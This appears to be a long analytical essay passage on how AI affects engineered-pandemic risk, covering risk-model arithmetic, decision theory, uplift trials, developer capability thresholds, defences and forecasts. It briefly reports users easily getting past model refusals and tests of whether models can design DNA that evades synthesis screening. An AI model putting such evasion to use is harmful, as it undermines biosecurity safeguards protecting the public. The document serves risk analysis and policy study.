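The interaction αβ is 0.0025 when each development raises the risk by 5%, 1 when each doubles it, and 81 when each raises it tenfold. It is mathematically second-order in all three cases, but it is a small correction only in the first.

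Whether effects add or multiply depends on how the harm comes about. Effects on separate routes to a pandemic roughly add, as when one attacker steals a virus from a laboratory and another designs a new one. Effects on necessary steps along a single route multiply. If an attacker has to design a virus and then produce it, and AI makes success at the first step ten times more likely while biotechnology does the same for the second, the attacker is a hundred times more likely to complete both. When two developments remove the same obstacle, their combined effect may be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. A novice with an automated laboratory that can carry out a difficult procedure gains little from an AI tutor that could teach it.

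Adding effects together can also exaggerate the danger. If AI made attacks ten times as common but made each one a tenth as likely to cause a pandemic, the overall risk wouldn't change. Adding the two changes to the original risk would instead give 1 + 9 − 0.9, or 9.1 times the original risk.

Probabilities can't rise above 100%, so a 5% chance can't increase a hundredfold. It is safer to multiply the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 7% chance of a pandemic over 75 years. If the rate rises 19-fold, the chance is 76%, and if it rises a hundredfold, the chance is over 99.9%. The choice between adding and multiplying still matters, but it changes the probability much less than it changes the hazard rate, because a pandemic is likely in both cases.

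The Taylor expansion is also limited because it extrapolates from how risk responds to small changes near today's level of AI. If that response changes abruptly at some point, for example when AI can direct laboratory work without a skilled person, the expansion may not show it.

### Failures with a shared cause

An analyst can estimate every individual risk correctly and still get the combination wrong. Suppose two barriers stand between an attacker and a dangerous virus. A company screens orders for synthetic DNA, and a laboratory checks the background of anyone who wants to use its equipment. Each barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in a million attempts.

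Reliability engineers have long known that backup systems seldom fail independently. Two pumps may lose power in the same flood. The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to allow for this. It splits the failure probability q of each barrier into a share β, due to causes that defeat both barriers at once, and a remainder that is independent:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If a tenth of failures share a cause, the attacker's chance of getting through both barriers is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. That is about 100 times the chance if failures were independent. A third barrier of the same kind would barely help. If failures were independent, it would reduce the chance to one in a billion, but if the shared cause defeats all three barriers, the chance stays at about one in 10,000.

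Even rare shared causes undermine the assumption of independence. If one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, the chance that both barriers fail is about twice what it would be if the failures were independent.

AI could easily cause both barriers to fail together. An attacker might use the same model to disguise a DNA order and forge a professional history, or both barriers might run on AI software with the same blind spots. AI could make joint failures far more common while leaving each barrier's failure rate at one in 1,000, if it prevented as many ordinary failures as it caused new ones. Anyone who checked the barriers separately would then find no effect from AI.

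The model treats a shared cause as defeating every barrier, which is too pessimistic when there are many barriers of different kinds. Engineers usually estimate β from records of past failures, but no comparable record exists for attackers who use advanced AI. A rough guess at β is still likely to be closer to the truth than assuming it is zero.

### Short and long horizons

A link between two parts of a system may be too weak to matter this year and still determine where the system ends up. Ando and Simon (1961) analysed this pattern in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They studied what they called nearly decomposable systems, in which variables fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. In a square table of every link's strength, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal and the others are close to zero.

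Suppose two offices share a wall. The air inside each office mixes within minutes, while heat leaking through the wall reduces the temperature difference between them by 1% an hour. Someone predicting the temperature at a desk in ten minutes can ignore the other office. But after 100 hours the difference has fallen to 37% of its original size, and after 300 hours to 5%. Someone predicting that far ahead can use a single temperature for each office, but has to include the leak, because it determines how the two temperatures change.

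In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) worked out how the accuracy of this approximation depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on the structure of the groups. An analyst who knows how strong the couplings are can therefore estimate the error.

A hospital preparing for next winter's flu can reasonably treat AI as fixed, because the virus spreads over weeks while AI's influence on biology builds up over years. The same assumption is much less suitable for Clancy's question, because in his model a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and decades more to reach most of the world.

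The shortcut also assumes that the links will stay weak, which is doubtful for AI. If AI accounts for 1% of biological risk today and that share grows by 30% a year, it reaches 14% in ten years and passes half in 15. These figures are invented, but if a link is getting stronger, an analyst can ignore it for less time. Even if leaving AI out of a study was justified in 2020, the study may need revising well before its forecast period ends.

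### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced a more general version of the problem. His 1954 theory of rational choice, a foundation of modern decision analysis, describes a person who can list every relevant state of the world, give each a probability and choose the act with the highest expected value. Savage thought this made sense only in a "small world". As Binmore (2017) recounts in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage called it "preposterous" to use the theory anywhere else.

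*Making decisions in large worlds* discusses two proverbs that Savage used to distinguish small worlds from large ones. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large world there are some bridges they can't cross until they come to them.

Any practical analysis replaces the large world with a small one, and the outcomes it treats as final are really the start of further gambles. Suppose a government is deciding whether to subsidise desktop machines that make DNA. An analyst values a world with cheap machines at 10 and a world without them at 8, and recommends the subsidy. But there is also a 30% chance that powerful AI models will be available to everyone. In that case the machines would be so dangerous that the world with them is worth nothing, while the world without them is still worth 8. The true value of the world with cheap machines is

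0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

and the government should refuse the subsidy. If the chance of such AI were below 20%, the simplified analysis would have given the right answer.

The small-world analysis would also have given the right answer if the analyst had valued the world with machines at 7 from the start. A small world can leave AI out entirely and still be reliable, as long as each outcome has the correct average value over everything that might follow. But nobody could have arrived at 7 without thinking about AI, so the analyst has to examine the large world at least roughly to find out whether the small one is good enough.

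### When even the direction is unknown

Some effects are so uncertain that nobody can say whether they are good or bad overall. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness*, a 2016 philosophy paper, that assuming these effects cancel out is reasonable in some cases and unjustified in others.

One of Greaves's examples is helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when she and her helper arrive at various places, which delays other people by a few seconds and eventually changes which children are conceived. Over the centuries, the consequences are far larger than the help itself. The good and bad consequences don't actually cancel out. If each of many independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the average size of their total is about 8 units after 100 effects and 80 after 10,000.

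Unforeseeable long-run effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and argues that people can ignore such effects when making decisions.

*Complex* cluelessness is harder to deal with. People have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen consequences would be substantially better, some reasons to think the other's would be, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that provides bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the fact that they are inconclusive is no reason to treat the two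 conclusions as equally likely.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. They are clueless when one option comes out better under some probabilities in the set and the other comes out better under others.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose in *Bracketing Cluelessness* that we can still choose by setting aside the beneficiaries for whom we are clueless about which option is better, and deciding on the basis of the rest. They call this "bracketing". It differs from bracketing out AI, which means setting aside a cause rather than beneficiaries.

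Their main example compares a donation for bed nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The numbers are units of welfare:

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Ill child with a wish | Future generations if resources run out | Future generations if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose resources have a 30% chance of running out after the wish donation. After the bed-net donation, which may increase the population, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The wish is worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50, or 6. By the same calculation, the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15, so the comparison is indeterminate. If we leave out future generations, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

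Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of the rule. The *bottom-up* version removes every individual for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the effects on the others. The *top-down* version looks for the largest groups for which the comparison of combined welfare is clear. They prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can choose an option that does less good whatever happens. For example, option A gives one person 1 unit and gives 10 units to either a second or a third person, depending on an event of unknown probability. Option B gives the first person nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of the other two would get nothing under A. B produces 20 units in total and A produces 11, however the event turns out. The bottom-up rule still chooses A, because the comparison is clear only for the first person, who does better under A.

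In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the pseudonymous writer Impartial Partially (2026) accepts that verdict. The first person has a definite complaint if we choose B, but neither of the others has one if we choose A. This is a coherent view of what people owe one another, but a strange one for a funder who wants to do the most good and knows in advance that B will do more.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because they set aside different people in different comparisons. Someone who followed such a ranking through a series of trades could end up with a strictly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out options that are worse on the probabilities alone, then applying the bracketing rule to those that remain. They aren't confident that this is the best solution, and suspect that this approach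 may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information.

Another objection to setting an effect aside comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who has argued that when someone's interests point both ways and we can't weigh them, we don't have a tie that other people's interests can break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a particular view of how reasons combine, which is the point in dispute. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 essay, dismisses this kind of bracketing as ad hoc.

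Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, had earlier worried about how to divide the effects. A donor could count the lives saved by bed nets and set the distant future aside, or could count only one possible future with an astronomical number of happy people, which the donation makes slightly less likely. Impartial Partially answers that the natural units are individual people, each with all the effects on them included. But our choices affect who will be born, so it is often unclear which individuals to compare. For the long-term future, Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead.

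### Is AI's effect on biological risk a case of cluelessness?

AI may help a terrorist grow a virus and may help a company design a vaccine, but these processes involve different people and work at different speeds. They aren't symmetric in a way that would make their effects cancel in expectation, so this isn't a case of simple cluelessness. Kollin and colleagues mention a similar problem within biology, where research on new pathogens is meant to prevent pandemics but may enable someone to make a weapon.

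Complex cluelessness is a better description, since there are good reasons to expect AI to raise biological risk and good reasons to expect it to lower it. Researchers can narrow the uncertainty about the next decade or so by measuring, for example, how much AI helps novices in a laboratory or how much time it saves in vaccine development. Such evidence is much less informative about the centuries after transformative AI, where complex cluelessness may be unavoidable.

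Even if we are clueless about AI's effect, the bracketing rule doesn't justify leaving AI out of a pandemic study. Someone who might die in a pandemic in 2035 is affected by both AI and the mask stockpile. Before applying the rule, the analyst has to consider everything that affects whether the stockpile makes that person better off, including AI. If AI makes the answer unclear, the bottom-up rule would set aside both the person and the benefit of the masks.

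A funder can sometimes choose well without knowing the direction of AI's effect. Suppose an analyst knows only that AI will multiply the losses averted by a stockpile by something between 0.5 and 3. If the stockpile costs $10 million and would avert $40 million of losses without AI, it will avert between $20 million and $120 million with AI, so it is worth buying at either extreme. If it costs $30 million, the net result could be anything from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $90 million, so the funder needs a view about AI's effect.

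## By what routes does AI raise or lower biological risk?

AI can affect biological risk in several ways at once, and each belongs in a different part of a risk model. An analyst of engineered pandemics might start with

expected deaths per year = A × s × L × (1 − r)

Here A is the number of serious attempts each year to cause a pandemic, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, L is the number of people the pandemic would kill if nobody responded, and r is the share of those deaths that vaccines and other responses prevent. For laboratory accidents, A would be the number of dangerous experiments.

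| Route | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Easier access to expertise | More people can make a serious attempt (A), and more attempts succeed (s) |
| Biological design tools | Skilled attackers can make something deadlier (L), and vaccine designers can respond better (r) |
| Faster science in general | Dangerous and protective knowledge both arrive sooner, so every term changes earlier |
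| Defence | Refusals, monitoring and DNA screening lower A and s, while better detection and vaccines raise r |

If AI doubled the number of attempts, raised their success rate by 40% and doubled the severity, expected deaths would rise 5.6-fold, because the terms multiply. A response that now prevents half of the deaths would have to prevent 91% of them to cancel the increase.

### How much does AI help a novice?

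Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person can do with AI than with other resources. Most of the evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of the alarm about them stems from a 2025 test. SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical troubleshooting knowledge that virologists gain in the lab. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even on questions in their own specialities.

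Many people had assumed that this kind of knowledge was *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. In Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, SecureBio's Jasper Götting suggests that people may call it tacit only because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a language model can.

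Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

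For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either, although the difference was nearly significant for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner.

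This result rules out less than it seems to. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest advantage on such tasks, though they may have given none. A tenfold advantage looks very unlikely.

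The participants' habits help explain why the advantage was small. Models often gave wrong answers when a task required exact genetic sequences, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

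For a risk model, the trial is evidence about s for one kind of attacker. It included no trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask better questions. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. The number of people who want to try is separate from s, and no laboratory trial can measure it.

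### Why do computer-based tests find more uplift?

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied biological work that people can do entirely at a computer. Their 57 participants were novices in biology, 47 of whom had a technical background and could program. They worked on eight sets of problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them.

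Several of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were available in both experiments, so better models can't be the main reason for the larger effect. The more likely reason is that AI helps most with the reading, planning and analysis in biology. Accuracy on a question and completion of a physical task are different measures, so dividing 4.16 by 1.42 doesn't show how much uplift is lost in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

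Zhang and colleagues also found that novices using the models often did worse than the models alone. AI *agents* reduce this problem because they carry out long tasks by themselves, leaving less for the human to get wrong. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading agents match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. If robots take over more of the manual work, the computer-based results will become a better guide to what a novice can achieve. But much of bioengineering still involves too many complicated steps to automate fully, according to Transformer.

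In a small trial in November 2026, the AI developer Reflection gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Ten used its new model, Beam, and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so the task was so hard that it could hardly distinguish the two models. Because everyone had AI, the trial measured only what releasing one more model would add. That could be close to nothing even if AI as a whole helped attackers a great deal.

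### Is knowledge what stops attackers?

Sceptics doubt that more knowledge would lead to many more attacks. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Most people with the skills have no wish to kill anyone. CSET also points out that an AI-generated design is only a digital prediction and does no physical harm until somebody makes it.

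By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks attacks have been rare partly because people with the motive seldom have the ability, which AI could give them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have the necessary skills and one in ten million of them would attack. The expected number of attackers is then 0.1. If AI gives the skills to ten million more people, of whom one in a million would attack, the expected number rises to 10.1. The number of capable people has grown 11-fold, but the expected number of attackers has grown 101-fold. If the newcomers were just as likely to attack as the original million, both would have grown 11-fold.

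Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to show whether knowledge is the real barrier. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, complicates both sides' arguments. In 1995 the cult made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway, but it released the chemical so ineffectively that far fewer people died than might have. Technical skill wasn't enough, which supports the sceptics. But the cult failed at planning, which language models do well. Most tests of biological uplift focus on laboratory work and cover planning much less.

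### Skilled attackers and a higher ceiling

Many of the experts Transformer interviewed worry less about novices than about people who already have training, such as a disgruntled virologist. Relative uplift can be a poor measure of this danger. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, the uplift is tenfold but adds just 0.09 percentage points, whereas raising a skilled team's chance from 20% to 30% is a 1.5-fold uplift that adds ten points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about states and other well-resourced groups. It adds that insiders are a special problem because they can bypass the checks that would stop an outsider.

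AI might also let skilled people make a more dangerous biological agent than they otherwise could. *Biological design tools* are AI systems trained on biological data, for example to predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, whereas scientists once needed months or years of laboratory work to determine a single one. Such tools are valuable for medicine, but in principle they could help someone alter a pathogen in ways that are unlikely to arise naturally, because evolution proceeds by small steps.

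Using the specialised tools takes expertise. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects the tools to require less expertise within a few years, as AI agents learn to operate them and explain their output in plain language. Novices could then reach a higher ceiling, and the separate effects on A and L would start to interact.

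Specialists at a June 2025 roundtable disagreed about how fast any of this will happen. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), some expected design tools to shorten each round of experiments, while others stressed that biological data are patchy and experiments hard to repeat. One participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The laboratory trial is still the best evidence on novices doing lab work, but it has a similar problem, because the models it used are more than a year old.

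### What do developers conclude about their own models?

The most detailed public evidence on newer models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's September 2026 document on Claude Mythos 5.1 defines in full the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons of that kind, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Roughly, CB-1 concerns how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, while CB-2 concerns how severe an attack could be.

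Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgement is partly a precaution. Anthropic had written of Mythos 5.1 that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model had passed CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert average of 0.221, but Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer too much from such scores.

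The second half rests largely on experts' opinions. Biologists who worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. The model produced few original ideas, misjudged what would work and made errors that only an expert was likely to catch. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly and shared several of these weaknesses.

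In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this verdict "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore stay below the threshold and still raise the risk a good deal.

In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Teams used it for 16 hours on test scenarios, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks what score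 would have changed it, and doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Other critics object to the form of the test. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that most of the case depends on models failing in exercises with human participants. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that a single all-or-nothing threshold makes it too easy to decide that partial evidence isn't enough, and proposes that companies commit in advance to intermediate levels that would trigger a response. Intermediate levels would also suit risk modelling, because an analyst needs to know how much the danger has grown, and it could have grown a lot or not at all without crossing the threshold.

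### What does AI do for defence?

AI companies can try to stop an attack at the outset by training models to refuse dangerous requests, but this is a weak barrier on its own. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed despite the safeguards.

Companies can also watch for misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that no law required Anthropic to act. Because the cases involved scientists, they fit the concern about trained people better than the concern about novices. Such monitoring doesn't work for models that people download and run on their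 own computers, and most biological design tools are open-source.

Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switched to a weaker model when it detected a risky biology question, and this happened to many people with harmless questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had cut such switches by about 85%. Until then, the filter that lowered A may also have lowered r a little by slowing medical researchers.

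The next barrier is buying DNA. Companies that make it can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would pass this screening and still function. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that even a full score would mean success in a laboratory. But an attacker may not need to evade screening, because no US law required sellers to screen orders when Transformer published its article.

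If an attack happens anyway, the outcome depends on detection and response. The US Defense Department has announced a project that uses AI to spot biological threats earlier. BioWatch, an older programme, is a reason for caution. The Federation of American Scientists notes that its sensors in American cities often raised false alarms over harmless natural microbes, and that officials lost trust in it. AI might reduce such errors by recognising patterns better, but there is little public evidence so far that it has.

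There is some evidence that AI helps defenders plan. Anthropic had five biologists, each paired with an AI expert, spend 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. A country with few specialists might therefore be able to prepare a response it couldn't have designed before.

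A plan for a vaccine leaves as much work to do as a plan for a virus. Defenders have trained staff and working laboratories, so they should turn AI's advice into results more easily than the novices in Hong and colleagues' study did. But they also have to run clinical trials, build factories and persuade people to accept the vaccine, and AI can't speed up all of these equally.

### Does defence gain as much as attack?

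Michael Dickens argues in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) that the danger would grow even if every AI model refused to help attackers. Dickens writes that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because biology hasn't advanced far enough. AI speeds up biology in general, and it seems impossible to advance the whole field without also producing the knowledge needed to make such a pathogen. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, a malicious scientist might be able to make one by 2036 without asking an AI for help.

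Dickens considers it irrelevant at this stage whether attack or defence is easier, because the ability to cause extinction is roughly zero now and will be above zero with enough knowledge. This shows that the risk will rise at some point, but its size will still depend on how good the defences are by then. One commenter disputes the starting point, guessing that states with modest budgets have had the ability for decades and never wanted to use it. If so, the risk isn't starting from zero, and any improvement in defence already matters.

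The argument that AI raises biological risk by accelerating science is strongest as a claim about a fixed date. Biological risk in 2036 will probably be higher with AI-accelerated science than without it. Dickens is less sure that this accelerated 2036 would be riskier than 2126 without the acceleration, when people would have similar knowledge.

Which comparison matters depends on what is delaying a defence. Suppose that, at the normal pace of science, a reliable defence would come 50 years after the discovery of a dangerous technique, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year in between. The total risk is about 4.9%. If AI makes all research ten times faster and the annual risk stays the same, the gap shrinks to five years and the total risk to about 0.5%. Faster research then makes the world much safer overall, even though the danger starts sooner.

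Now suppose the defence is already known but takes 30 years to build, because it means installing air filters in every large building. At the normal pace, scientists foresee the dangerous technique 30 years ahead and the filters are ready in time. With research ten times faster, they get three years' warning, and people are unprotected for 27 years. At 0.1% a year, that adds a 2.7% risk. Dickens means this second kind of problem when he warns that governments will have less time to respond.

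A commenter objects that Dickens assumes AI will accelerate biology but not the institutions that manage it. Another points to computer security, where the makers of a powerful model can give defenders early access so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody can update people's immune systems the way a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. Even a commenter who is hostile to Dickens's argument and thinks defence has the advantage in most of computer security says we don't know whether the same is true in biology.

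Others prefer to change what AI accelerates. Governments and companies could direct it towards monitoring for new pathogens and tracking dangerous research, which might gain time without slowing everything else. Anthropic already does something similar with access to its models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. This gives approved researchers a head start, but only until someone releases an equally capable model without the restrictions.

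## How much do forecasters think AI changes the risk of a pandemic?

Laboratory trials and tests of AI models measure individual steps on the way to a pandemic. Researchers have to rely on judgement to turn those measurements into a probability, because there has never been an AI-assisted pandemic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with computer security, where experts can base their estimates on decades of recorded break-ins. There have been few biological attacks to learn from, so most estimates of AI's effect come from asking experts and forecasters in a structured way.

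### The fivefold rise

The best-known figure comes from a 2025 study, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a specific ability.

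The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts forecast similar increases for several other AI abilities, and superforecasters gave similar answers. If these rates held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

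Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach this score until after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after they answered, SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the abilities, answering long questions about biological threats well. TIME reported the study in July 2025 under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline goes further than the evidence, since the experts gave the 1.5% for a situation most of them thought was years away. They might have answered differently once they knew it had arrived.

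The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. They then assumed that developers would keep the most advanced models off the open internet and protect them against *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), and that major economies would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both measures, the median fell to 0.4%, which removes nearly nine-tenths of the increase. But DNA screening was not yet compulsory, so 0.4% was not an estimate of the risk at the time.

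Oddly, the experts gave a lower risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza than if it scored highly on a test, though the first is a much bigger change. They may have thought that a high score would also mean more help for trained biologists. The difference could also be noise, since 46 people's guesses about rare events aren't precise enough to separate 1.25% from 1.5%.

### From a laboratory result to a death toll

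The experts' 1.5% does not show how they got from a test score to an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out every step. The model covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 study. Righetti multiplies six quantities:

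expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also do it outside one, where they would need to obtain materials and avoid the police. R is the share of that last group who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%, and D is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million on average.

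The AI scenario assumes that a trial finds AI raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It also assumes that AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. The table shows Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
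|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million capable people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

O stays the same because Righetti assumes that the people AI makes capable would have less natural ability, which roughly offsets the better plans AI gives them.

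The attacks add up to 0.0081 a year without the new AI abilities and 0.0568 with them. If one in five attacks starts an epidemic, the annual risk rises from 0.16% to 1.14%. Righetti's figures of 0.15% and 1.05% differ slightly because they come from simulations that draw each quantity at random from a range.

In those simulations the number of capable people grows 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are in groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to attack. Amodei worries instead that AI will give the ability to people who are more likely to have the motive. If capable STEM graduates were as willing to attack as the PhDs, the risk with AI would be nearly 4%.

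Almost half of the rise comes from doubling R in two of the groups. Righetti reasons that more people would try if they knew AI had made success more likely. That is plausible, but a laboratory trial can't test it. If AI changed only people's skills, the risk in the table would rise to about 0.7%.

Righetti estimates that AI would raise deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a figure the US government uses, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion. Righetti calls the death estimates expected values, but they are medians across the simulations, not means. The difference is large because the 90% range for the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 deaths to 305,000. A lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities with a few very large values) with that range has a mean of about 80,000. A funder who wants to minimise expected deaths needs the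 mean, so the extra 12,000 is probably several times too low on Righetti's own assumptions.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. In their median estimate, the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is only weak confirmation, because they had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers first. They still disagreed widely, and for some quantities one reviewer's range didn't overlap with another's.

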